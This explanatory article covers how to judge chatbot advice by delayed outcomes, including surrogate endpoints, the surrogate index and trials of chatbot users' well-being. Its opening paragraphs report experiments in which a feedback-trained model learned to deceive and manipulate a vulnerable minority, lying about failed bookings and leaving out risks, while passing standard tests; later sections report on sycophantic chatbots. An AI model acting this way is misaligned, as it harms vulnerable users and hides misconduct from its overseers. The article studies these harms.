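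This makes the problem of averages worse. In the diet example, the 25 girls who fell ill were hard to find because they were few, but they had received the same plan as everyone else. In the experiment, the model learned in training to treat the vulnerable minority differently because those users approved. A developer who read a random sample of conversations would find about 98% of them fine, and the rest would have good ratings. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than before training.

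The researchers tried two remedies, and both worked only in part. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This improved the model's scores on standard tests but barely reduced its harmful behaviour in the therapy-like conversations. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking instead.

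In one of the simulations, users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked the model for advice. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. It may be less so for dieting, where the weight loss a user wants can come before the harm, although it would take weeks to appear rather than a few messages.

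These experiments used only simulated users, who may be easier to win over than real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by commercial standards. Their main argument is that the result holds even if most real users are unlike the simulated ones, because a small minority who are similar is enough. They also expect paid raters to be harder to exploit, since a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer and so can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

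### Would it help to ask again a year later?

Collecting ratings a year later would work well for some harms. Users who had followed wrong advice about a tax form would have received their penalty notices by then, would know whom to blame, and would probably be glad to say so. With the diet plan, the chatbot could show the girl her old plan and ask what she thinks of it now, but the developer would run into trouble with non-response, memory and attribution.

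The girls who fell ill may be the least likely to answer. Patton and colleagues suspected this of students with anorexia, even though their survey was unusually thorough. They questioned students at school, telephoned those who were absent, and got answers at least once from 95.8% of the sample. A chatbot that messages old accounts will get a far lower response rate. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a 2026 study that involved eBay's staff and users, found that feedback forms often didn't make clear how people would benefit from answering. Someone who no longer uses the chatbot has even less to gain.

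Suppose a fifth of the healthy girls reply after a year, but only a tenth of the ill ones. Of the 1,000 dieters, 195 healthy girls and two or three ill ones would answer. The share of ill girls would appear to be about 1.3%, roughly half the true figure. The developer couldn't correct this without knowing which of the girls who didn't reply had fallen ill. Paying people to reply would bring in more answers, but not necessarily from the girls who are avoiding the subject.

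The developer may still have the conversation and can show it to her, so she doesn't have to remember what was said. But the transcript doesn't record how she ate or felt that month, and her illness may have changed how she remembers it. Patton and colleagues mention an earlier study of eating disorders whose participants were, on average, eight years past their first symptoms, which made it difficult to separate the causes of the illness from what had affected its course.

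Even if everyone replied and remembered perfectly, each of the 25 ill girls would still have to judge whether she would have fallen ill without the plan. If dieting causes the whole difference in risk, about 23 of them fell ill because they dieted. If Stice is right that dieting is mostly a sign of risk, perhaps none did. The girls' memories and ratings could be identical in both cases, since either way all 25 dieted and then fell ill.

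Some of the other 975 girls would complain too. Dieters in the cohort studies tended to gain more weight over the years than non-dieters, and a girl who has regained the weight she lost may well give the plan a thumbs-down. If 100 girls did so, their complaints would outnumber those of the ill girls by four to one. A developer who trained on these ratings might teach the chatbot to write plans that keep weight off for longer, which could mean stricter plans.

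A delayed survey is much more useful if it asks about the girl's health rather than the chatbot. Suppose the developer had randomly assigned some girls to receive a plan and others to be asked about their reasons first, then asked both groups the same questions about eating a year later. It could compare the number of illnesses in each group without any girl needing to know what had caused hers. Bastani and colleagues used this kind of comparison to find a loss that their students had missed. Non-response could still distort the results if ill girls in one group were more reluctant to answer than ill girls in the other. The developer would also have to wait at least a year for the results, and may well have replaced the model by then.

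## When can an early measurement stand in for a late outcome?

An early measurement can stand in for a late outcome if treatments that improve the first reliably improve the second. Researchers can check this only against trials that ran long enough to record both. None of the obvious early measurements for diet advice has support from such trials, although some could still serve as warnings.

Counting illnesses in a randomised comparison of two kinds of answer takes years. A six-week measurement that led to the same conclusion would give the developer a result while the model was still in use.

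Medical researchers call such a measurement a surrogate endpoint. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's glossary, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), defines it as a substitute for directly measuring "how a patient feels, functions, or survives". For a validated surrogate, strong clinical data show that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has good scientific support but too little clinical data, and a candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. US regulators can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a reasonably likely surrogate, but they have required the maker to run trials afterwards to confirm the benefit.

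### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat and raised deaths

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors hoped the drugs would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in the late 1980s.

The investigators first tested three drugs on 2,309 patients. In 1,727 of them, a portable heart monitor showed that one of the drugs had suppressed the extra beats. Only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in every participant. The table shows the results for two of the drugs after an average of ten months, as reported in the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989).

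| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat, and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

Patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of patients on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. In the final count, which Journal Watch summarised, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo.

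If a trial had ended with the heart monitor readings, the drug would have appeared successful. Doctors were also unlikely to notice the extra deaths among their own patients. A doctor who treated 20 such people would have seen about one extra death in ten months, in a group where some deaths were expected, while the monitor readings showed the drug working.

### What Prentice required of a surrogate

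The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard in the same year. He wanted a surrogate for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the late outcome. *Informed decision‐making* gives his original version, which concerns the rate at which patients reach the outcome over time. A simpler version uses *W* for the treatment, *S* for the early measurement and *Y* for the late outcome. P(Y | W) is the probability of the outcome for someone whose treatment we know. Researchers usually check four conditions:

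1. The treatment changes the late outcome: P(Y | W) ≠ P(Y).
2. The treatment changes the early measurement: P(S | W) ≠ P(S).
3. The early measurement predicts the late outcome: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).
4. Once we know the early measurement, the treatment tells us nothing more about the late outcome: P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because the early measurement has to capture the treatment's entire effect on the late outcome. The heart drugs can't have met it. If they had affected survival only by suppressing extra beats, and fewer extra beats meant a lower risk, deaths would have fallen. Deaths rose, so the drugs must have harmed patients in some other way.

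Checking the first and fourth conditions requires a trial that recorded the late outcome, which a surrogate is supposed to make unnecessary. The fourth is also easy to meet by accident. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, which applied the criteria to a drug for multiple sclerosis, counts the condition as met if the treatment's effect on the outcome is no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the surrogate. A small trial can produce that result because it has too few patients to detect an effect. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

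### Why a correlation isn't enough

Many early measurements meet the third condition and still fail as surrogates. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons, all of which could apply to a diet plan.

The treatment may affect the outcome directly, as the heart drugs did. A plan might help a girl lose weight and also teach her to judge every meal, and her weight would reflect only the first effect.

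The correlation may also come from confounding. Girls with supportive families might find it easier both to follow a sensible plan and to stay well. Weight loss would then correlate with good health because family support helps with both, so a chatbot that helped other girls lose weight might not make them healthier.

The third reason is that people act on the early measurement. Buyse and colleagues give the example of breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. If the drugs do not clear the tumour, the doctor may choose a more aggressive treatment afterwards, so patients with a poor early result may live as long as the rest. Similarly, a mother who notices her daughter losing weight may take her to a doctor. Early weight loss might then look harmless in the data because adults responded to it.

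### Checking a surrogate across many trials

Researchers usually validate a surrogate by collecting many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome. For each trial, they calculate the treatment's effect on each. If the treatments with the largest effects on the surrogate also had the largest effects on the outcome, the surrogate can predict the result of a similar new trial. The measure of fit is *R*², the share of the variation between trials in the effect on the outcome that the effect on the surrogate accounts for. It runs from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction).

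Buyse and colleagues compare two surrogates in breast cancer. One is complete response, meaning the drugs given before surgery have cleared the tumour. The other is disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies.

| | Complete response | Disease-free survival |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | Survival without a further event such as relapse | Overall survival |
| Trials (patients) | 12 (11,955) | 8 (21,480) |
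| Link in individual patients | Strong: events at 0.44 times the rate | Strong: correlation of 0.90 |
| *R*² across trials | 0.03 | 0.85 |

Patients whose tumours disappear do much better than other patients, but knowing that a new drug clears more tumours is almost no help in predicting whether it will improve survival. A doctor can use the link in individual patients to judge who is in danger. A regulator choosing between drugs needs evidence across trials that the drugs which clear more tumours also improve survival more. A chatbot developer choosing between two versions of an answer needs the same kind of evidence as the regulator, showing that changes which improve the early measurement also improve the late outcome.

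A good surrogate is worth finding because it can save years of waiting. In the trials of disease-free survival, it took about six years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die. But a surrogate that was once valid can become less reliable as treatments change. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed had an *R*² of 0.98 for survival when few other drugs were available afterwards, but 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues also warn that a drug that works in a new way may break a link that held for older drugs. This is a concern for AI too, because the technology changes every few months.

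### When early success hides later harm

A treatment can improve a surrogate that itself improves the outcome, and still make the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) defined this as the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, and showed that it could happen even with surrogates that met several of the formal definitions then in use.

The figures below come from an invented example in which a developer randomly assigns 2,000 girls to receive diet advice or not, records who loses weight in the first six weeks, and learns years later who stayed well.

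| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lose weight early | 200 (20%) | 600 (60%) |
| Of these, stay well | 196 (98%) | 570 (95%) |
| Don't lose weight early | 800 (80%) | 400 (40%) |
| Of these, stay well | 768 (96%) | 372 (93%) |
| **All who stay well** | **964 (96.4%)** | **942 (94.2%)** |

The advice triples the number of girls who lose weight. With or without the advice, girls who lose weight are more likely to stay well than those who don't. Yet 58 girls fall ill with the advice, compared with 36 without it.

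This result combines two effects. The advice moves an extra 40% of the girls into the category where the share who stay well is two points higher, which adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points. But within both categories that share is three points lower with the advice, so the net change is 0.8 − 3.0 = −2.2 points. After six weeks, the developer can see only the first effect.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions, from earlier work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule out the paradox:

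1. People with better early results have better late outcomes, both with and without the treatment.
2. The treatment shifts the early results upwards.
3. Among people with the same early result, those who had the treatment do at least as well later as those who did not. In symbols, P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s), where 1 means with the treatment and 0 without.

The diet example meets the first two but fails the third, because 95% is less than 98% and 93% is less than 96%. The developer could discover this only with late outcomes from girls who had received the advice.

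The paradox can also arise without any separate harmful effect, if users differ in ways nobody has recorded. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a subscription service where a change makes loyal customers much more active and wavering customers slightly less so. Suppose 900 loyal customers watch two hours more a week, and 99% of them keep subscribing, as before. The other 100 customers, who are wavering, watch half an hour less, and the share who keep subscribing falls from 50% to 40%. Average viewing rises by 1.75 hours, but the company loses ten more subscribers than it would have without the change. A diet plan that suited most girls but upset a vulnerable few could raise an average score in the same way.

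Statisticians are still developing ways to tell when this danger is real. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reviews recent attempts, including a method by Ma and colleagues that bounds the share of people who could be harmed despite a good early result.

### The surrogate index

One early measurement will often miss something, so economists have developed a way to combine several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use older data to predict the late outcome from everything measured early, and then compare the predictions in a new experiment. *X* stands for what researchers know about people beforehand, such as age or previous illness. The method has four steps:

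1. Find older data that include *S*, *X* and the late outcome *Y*, and learn the average outcome for each combination: h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]. This function is the surrogate index.
2. Run a new experiment and record *S* and *X*, without waiting for *Y*.
3. Calculate h(S, X) for every participant.
4. Average the results in each arm and subtract: estimated effect = mean of h(S, X) with the treatment − mean of h(S, X) without it.

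The older data don't have to record who received the treatment, so a chatbot developer could in principle learn the index from a cohort study that began before chatbots existed. Three assumptions have to hold for the estimate to be right:

- **Unconfoundedness.** In the new experiment, nothing beyond *X* influences both who gets the treatment and how they do. Random assignment takes care of this.
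- **Surrogacy.** Among people with the same *S* and *X*, the treatment makes no further difference to *Y*. This is Prentice's fourth condition.
- **Comparability.** People with the same *S* and *X* have the same outcomes in the older data as in the new experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes this as the same underlying relationship between short term and long term in both sets of data.

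The older data must also contain people like those in the experiment. If no one in a 1990s cohort lost weight as fast as some of the chatbot's users, the index's predictions for those users are only guesses.

In the diet example, suppose the older data come from girls who received no advice. The index is then 98% for those who lose weight early and 96% for the others. The prediction with advice is 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 96 = 97.2%. Without advice it is 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 96 = 96.4%. The index therefore predicts that advice produces a gain of 0.8 points, but the true effect is a loss of 2.2 points.

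The surrogacy assumption failed because girls with the same early result did worse if they had received the advice. Strictly speaking, comparability failed too, since half the girls in the experiment had received advice and none in the older data had. But fixing that would not have corrected the prediction. If the older data had been an equal mix of advised and unadvised girls, the index would have been 95.75% for those who lost weight and 95% for the rest, and it would still have predicted a gain (0.3 points).

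The developer could not have detected the fault using its own data. As Athey and colleagues point out, the older data lack the treatment and the new experiment lacks the outcome, so neither can be used to test the assumptions. The developer could at least have calculated how large a hidden harm would have to be to change the decision. A harm that lowered the chance of staying well by more than 0.8 points in both categories would have turned the predicted gain into a loss.

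Adding measurements can repair surrogacy if they pick up the harm. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement that raises clicks but not sales. An index based on clicks alone would be wrong, and adding time spent on the seller's website would help to correct it. In the diet example, the missing measurement might be preoccupation with food. Suppose that 5% of unadvised girls and 15% of advised girls are preoccupied at six weeks, and that in the older data preoccupied girls are 30 percentage points less likely to stay well. The index would then add 0.4 × 2 for weight loss and subtract 0.1 × 30 for preoccupation, which gives exactly the true loss of 2.2 percentage points.

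This works only if someone thinks to measure preoccupation and the 30 points reflect what preoccupation does to girls. If some other trait made girls both preoccupied and ill, the index would overstate how much illness the advice caused. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases with such hidden factors.

### How the predictions compared with real results

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for people on welfare in California. The programme had randomly assigned 5,445 people in Riverside to take part or not, and researchers had their employment records for the next nine years. They set aside the long-term Riverside results, learned the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and tried to predict those results from Riverside's early records.

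The true effect was a rise of 6.4 percentage points in the average employment rate over the nine years. The table compares two ways of estimating it early. The simple estimate assumes that the effect so far will continue.

| Records used | Simple estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | +4.9 | +1.1 |
| First 9 months | +10.4 | +4.2 |
| First 18 months | +11.7 | +6.1 |
| First 3 years | +10.8 | +6.5 |

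After 18 months, the index was nearly right, while the simple estimate was almost twice the true figure because the programme's effect later faded. The index also gave a more precise estimate than waiting for the real outcome, with a standard error 35% smaller for employment. But someone who had stopped at nine months would have underestimated the effect by a third, and they couldn't have known from the nine-month data alone that 18 months was the right time to stop.

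The researchers had the real results, so they could test the assumptions. Surrogacy looked reasonable with 18 months of records, but comparability did not, because people in Riverside had slightly lower employment than people elsewhere with the same early records. The prediction may have been accurate anyway because a difference that affects both arms equally cancels out when one arm's outcome is subtracted from the other's. Without the surrogacy assumption, the 18-month data were compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

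This result is encouraging for job training, where early employment is the outcome itself measured sooner, but an eating disorder that begins three years later has no such early version. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of surrogates that have worked for particular kinds of programme, so researchers would know in advance what to measure and for how long.

Internet companies have run far more checks, over shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 test versions. An index based on the first 14 days led to the same launch decision as the full 63 days about 95% of the time. This makes the method look more accurate than it is, because most versions had no clear effect and neither approach would have launched them. Of the versions the index would have launched, 79%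 also qualified for launch at 63 days. The index identified 65% of all the versions that qualified at 63 days. It would not have launched any version that turned out to significantly harm the company's measure.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the missed improvements don't matter much, because a company that tests faster can try more ideas. That reasoning works for missed improvements, but a developer can't make up for a missed harm by running more experiments.

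*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index of early data with revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect. The study also used the index's predictions to decide which customers to target. Decisions based directly on early revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, so it mattered how the early data were combined.

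Google had a problem closer to delayed harm. Showing more ads brings in more clicks at first, but people may learn to ignore them, which the company calls ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this. One group of users saw a changed page for months while another saw the normal page, and then both groups saw the same page. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned during the earlier months.

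The team then built a model that predicted this learning from early measurements. *Focus on the Long-Term* reports that the quality of the advertisements, including the page people reached after clicking, mattered most. Google cut the number of advertisements on smartphones by about half over two years, and according to the team, both users and the business benefited. Short experiments alone might have favoured more advertisements.

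The model was based on very few data points because each one was a study lasting about three months. It also covered only some kinds of change. Hohnhold and colleagues found the effects of changing the page's design much harder to predict than the effects of changing the number or ranking of advertisements.

### What 15 platforms learned about reversals

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that an effect often changes in size between the short and the long run but rarely changes direction. Microsoft, for instance, once looked for an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and couldn't find any.

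The exceptions are more relevant to diet advice than the rule.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook stopped using some quality signals, including one against clickbait | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
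| Bing deliberately made search results worse | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

All four involve the difference between what attracts people now and what they value later. A diet plan that pleases a teenager today could easily be another example. The companies discovered the reversals because dissatisfied people eventually used the product less. But a girl who develops an eating disorder might use a chatbot more, and then even two years of usage data would show no reversal.

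Companies also know less about harmful changes than about beneficial ones. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually end an experiment early if it is going badly, so the long experiments available for checking a surrogate contain few large negative effects. A surrogate that predicts gains well may never have been tested on a serious loss. Short experiments also tend to over-represent very active users and can miss people who have stopped visiting.

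Surrogates learned from ordinary behaviour did worse than those learned from experiments. At Pandora, an internet radio company, researchers ran a 21-month experiment on the number of advertisements and compared the results with estimates that did not use the random assignment. In the 2025 paper on this work, cited by Sigerson and colleagues, the estimates were often wrong and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with detailed statistical controls. This is a reason not to learn a surrogate for diet advice from cohort studies alone.

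The participants also thought that surrogates work well only for the kinds of changes used to validate them. They concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, although even a few such experiments can help evaluate a surrogate. Their outcomes were business measures, such as the number of daily visitors after six months. No platform in the report describes checking an early measurement against a diagnosis made years later.

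### Candidates for diet advice

A developer could try to predict later eating disorders from early weight change, a screening questionnaire, body dissatisfaction or repeated questions about weight. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely accepted way to grade the evidence for using an early measurement, or surrogate, in place of a late outcome. The weakest support is a plausible biological reason to expect the two to be linked, followed by an observed link between them in individuals. The strongest is evidence from randomised trials that treatments which change the surrogate also change the outcome.

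| Early measurement | Link with later illness in individuals | Evidence that changing it changes later illness |
|---|---|---|
| Weight change in the first weeks | Unclear, even in direction | None from the diet trials, which had too few cases |
| Eating-disorder screening score | Some, for scores of restrictive eating | None for diet advice |
| Body dissatisfaction | Predicts later dieting in girls | None for diet advice |
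| Repeated questions about weight | No direct evidence; magazine reading is the closest | None |

**Early weight change** is the easiest candidate to measure and probably the worst surrogate. Weight loss can mean that a moderate plan is working or that a girl is becoming ill, so it is useless as a surrogate if we can't tell which. Early weight loss may not even predict later weight, since teenagers who dieted in Project EAT tended to gain more than others over ten years. The diet trials had too few cases of illness to show whether weight loss predicts it.

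**Screening scores** are better stand-ins for a late outcome because they measure parts of the illness itself, such as bingeing or fear of gaining weight. Yamamiya and Stice found that restrictive eating predicted later eating disorders, but this is a link within individuals, like the link between a vanished tumour and survival. *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* makes the same distinction for psychiatry. Patients with milder early symptoms may do better in the end, but a treatment that eases those symptoms may not change the final outcome.

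The parts of a score can also move in opposite directions, as in CALERIE 2, where restraint rose and binge eating fell. Whether a questionnaire counted the diet as harmful or beneficial would have depended on whether it gave more weight to restraint or to bingeing. In the trial of 123 women, binge eating rose only temporarily on the stricter diet, so a developer who measured once could have reached either conclusion, depending on when they measured.

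Acting ethically can also make a surrogate harder to validate. Researchers who find that a 15-year-old has an alarming score ought to get her help. If the help works, the score will no longer predict illness, for the same reason that tumour response can stop predicting survival.

**Body dissatisfaction** comes earlier and may lead to dieting and illness separately. If so, a change in it after a diet plan would be hard to interpret. A girl who loses some weight might feel better about her body for a few weeks while becoming more dependent on losing more. Her score would improve while her risk rose, as in the surrogate paradox.

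Researchers could get better evidence from the trials of body-image programmes that supplied Yamamiya and Stice's participants. They could check whether the programmes that reduced body dissatisfaction most also prevented the most eating disorders. If they did, that would support using body dissatisfaction as a surrogate for eating disorders when evaluating similar programmes. The result might not apply to diet plans, which affect girls differently.

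**Repeated questions about weight** are the only one of the four measurements that a developer already records for every user. They might reflect preoccupation, and the Project EAT results on girls who read magazine articles about dieting give some reason for concern. But the count depends heavily on how the chatbot behaves. A version that refuses to discuss diets would get fewer questions because girls would ask elsewhere, and a version that sends weekly reminders would get more. One of the workshop's participants gave a similar example, in which a company wants people to be active after seven days, so it sends them a notification every seven days. The early number rises but no longer predicts long-term use as it did before. The count of questions could still help identify a user who needs a gentler answer, even if it can't show which version of the chatbot is safer.

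The EDIT Collaboration's individual records from weight management trials come closest to the data a proper validation needs. They could show whether programmes that changed an early score also changed symptoms months later. They are less likely to show whether those programmes changed rates of diagnosed illness, which is rare in such trials.

For now, a developer can use a screening score as a warning of harm but not as proof of safety. If girls who received one version of the advice score clearly worse after six weeks than girls who received another, the developer has good reason to hold the first version back, even though the warning might be false. Equal scores would be a much weaker reason to release it, because the questionnaire might not cover the harm. Training the chatbot to keep the scores low could also make them a less reliable measure of health.

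## What have studies that followed chatbot users found so far?

People who talk to chatbots about personal matters tend to like the conversations and often say they acted on the advice, but a few weeks later they are rarely better off. Some studies found that users became lonelier or slightly less satisfied with the people around them. One found small benefits from an app built to improve well-being. The longest follow-ups lasted about a year. None of the studies below measured disordered eating, so they offer only indirect evidence about a teenager's diet plan. But unlike rubric scores or thumbs-up ratings, they record how people were doing after the conversation.

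### Three weeks after a single conversation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, ran the trial that comes closest to testing ordinary advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 British adults. Each chose a topic from health, careers or relationships and talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

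The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine conditions. In eight, participants discussed a personal problem with the chatbot. These eight covered every combination of three settings: whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions told it to give concrete advice, and whether it could see what participants had written about themselves. In the ninth, the control, participants chatted about their hobbies. About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

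At that point, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had also made suggestions to those who talked about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed its advice. The 75.6% figure therefore overstates the chatbot's influence. Some people may have said yes to please the researchers, and others would have done what the chatbot suggested anyway.

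Participants were not much more cautious when the stakes were higher. More than 60% followed high-stakes advice, as rated by an AI grader that estimated how serious, irreversible and time-consuming each recommendation was. All participants were adults, and the younger ones were more likely to follow advice. Giving the chatbot access to personal information slightly raised the share who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

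The advice itself looked safe. A second AI model, trained on examples graded by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, checked every message before the participant saw it. When it flagged a message as harmful, GPT-4o generated a replacement. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages by hand and concluded that 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these.

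That review covered only messages the filter had caught, so the true share may be higher. The experts who graded the training examples often disagreed about how harmful a piece of advice was. The filter also removed the worst messages, so the well-being results apply to a safer chatbot than the GPT-4o people were using at home.

Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, health, sleep and social life into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the difference was gone. People who followed the chatbot's advice had improved more than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. The people who followed the advice may simply have been more motivated to change something in their lives.

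The researchers also looked for individuals who had got worse. In each condition, about 6–8% of participants showed a marked rise in symptoms of depression or anxiety. The rate was similar in the control group, who had talked about hobbies, so these figures don't suggest that the advice caused the rise. Because the control group also talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show how participants would have done without one.

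### What changes over several weeks

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions*, Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of flattery within a single session. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied its effects over three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal decisions. The researchers chose topics where approval could cause harm, such as neglecting sleep or continuing an unhealthy way of coping.

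Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood than users of the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. At the end of the study, they were less satisfied with their real social lives, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. They still spent as much time with other people as before.

The difference of 0.19 points is small, at 0.20 standard deviations, and would place the average user of the sycophantic chatbot at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. The researchers had also preregistered this measure as exploratory, so it was not one of the four outcomes in their main predictions. Only one of those four clearly changed. Users of the sycophantic chatbot moved 0.37 points on a seven-point scale toward preferring it over friends and family for advice. They did not feel less understood by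 other people or become less humble about their own opinions.

These comparisons may overstate the effect of ordinary flattery. Chatbots tend to agree with their users by default, so the researchers had a second model remove approving language from the neutral chatbot's answers. A comparison with a standard chatbot might well have shown a smaller difference.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 other people try all three chatbots, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. This was a separate study, so it doesn't show whether people who had become less satisfied with their friends would still have chosen the sycophantic chatbot.

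Ratings can also change with use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, by adjusting the internal activity of a Llama model. After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to four points.

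A developer who collected ratings on the first day would therefore have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. Over time, people came to like the warm versions less and the formal ones more, and they never found the warm versions more helpful.

Attachment changed in the opposite direction. Users' sadness when conversations ended was six points higher with the warmer versions, and the gap grew over the month. Much of the rise came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. Liking and attachment can therefore change in opposite directions, which makes return visits even harder to interpret.

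Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants became more attached to the chatbot while liking it less. They classified this pattern as showing signs of dependence, which is not a diagnosis. If each measure had risen or fallen at random, about a quarter of participants would have shown the same pattern. The comparison between warmer and colder versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern.

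After four weeks, the chatbot's warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

The two trials' results conflict on one point, whether people feel more understood by a chatbot over time. That feeling increased over three weeks in the sycophancy trial but decreased over four weeks in the warmth trial. The reason is unclear because the trials used different chatbots, topics and questions.

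Google DeepMind ran a shorter trial of personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot every day for five days about their relationships. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had information from a survey, and the third group's had neither. Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot, think it more competent and be more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made little difference to these trends.

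Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure matters more than personalisation, but they randomly assigned only personalisation. Everyone had five conversations, so they estimated the effect of exposure by comparing the same people earlier and later. By the end, people in two of the groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The chatbot may have caused this, but so may five days of thinking about difficult relationships. Because there was no group without a chatbot, it is unclear which did.

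### Comparing chatbot use with something else

In a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to a kind of topic. Because every group used a chatbot, a harm that all the chatbots caused would not show up as a difference between groups.

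The first version of Fang and colleagues' paper reported that people assigned a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely than people assigned a text chatbot, after adjusting for time spent. But being assigned a voice chatbot led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for something the assignment changed can produce misleading differences. The revised version reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Heavy use may have caused this, or people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the chatbot more.

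In a much larger French trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked adults in the treatment group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the control group carried on as usual. The treatment group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and lower in mood than the control group. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the treatment group ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. The treatment group still enjoyed the conversations.

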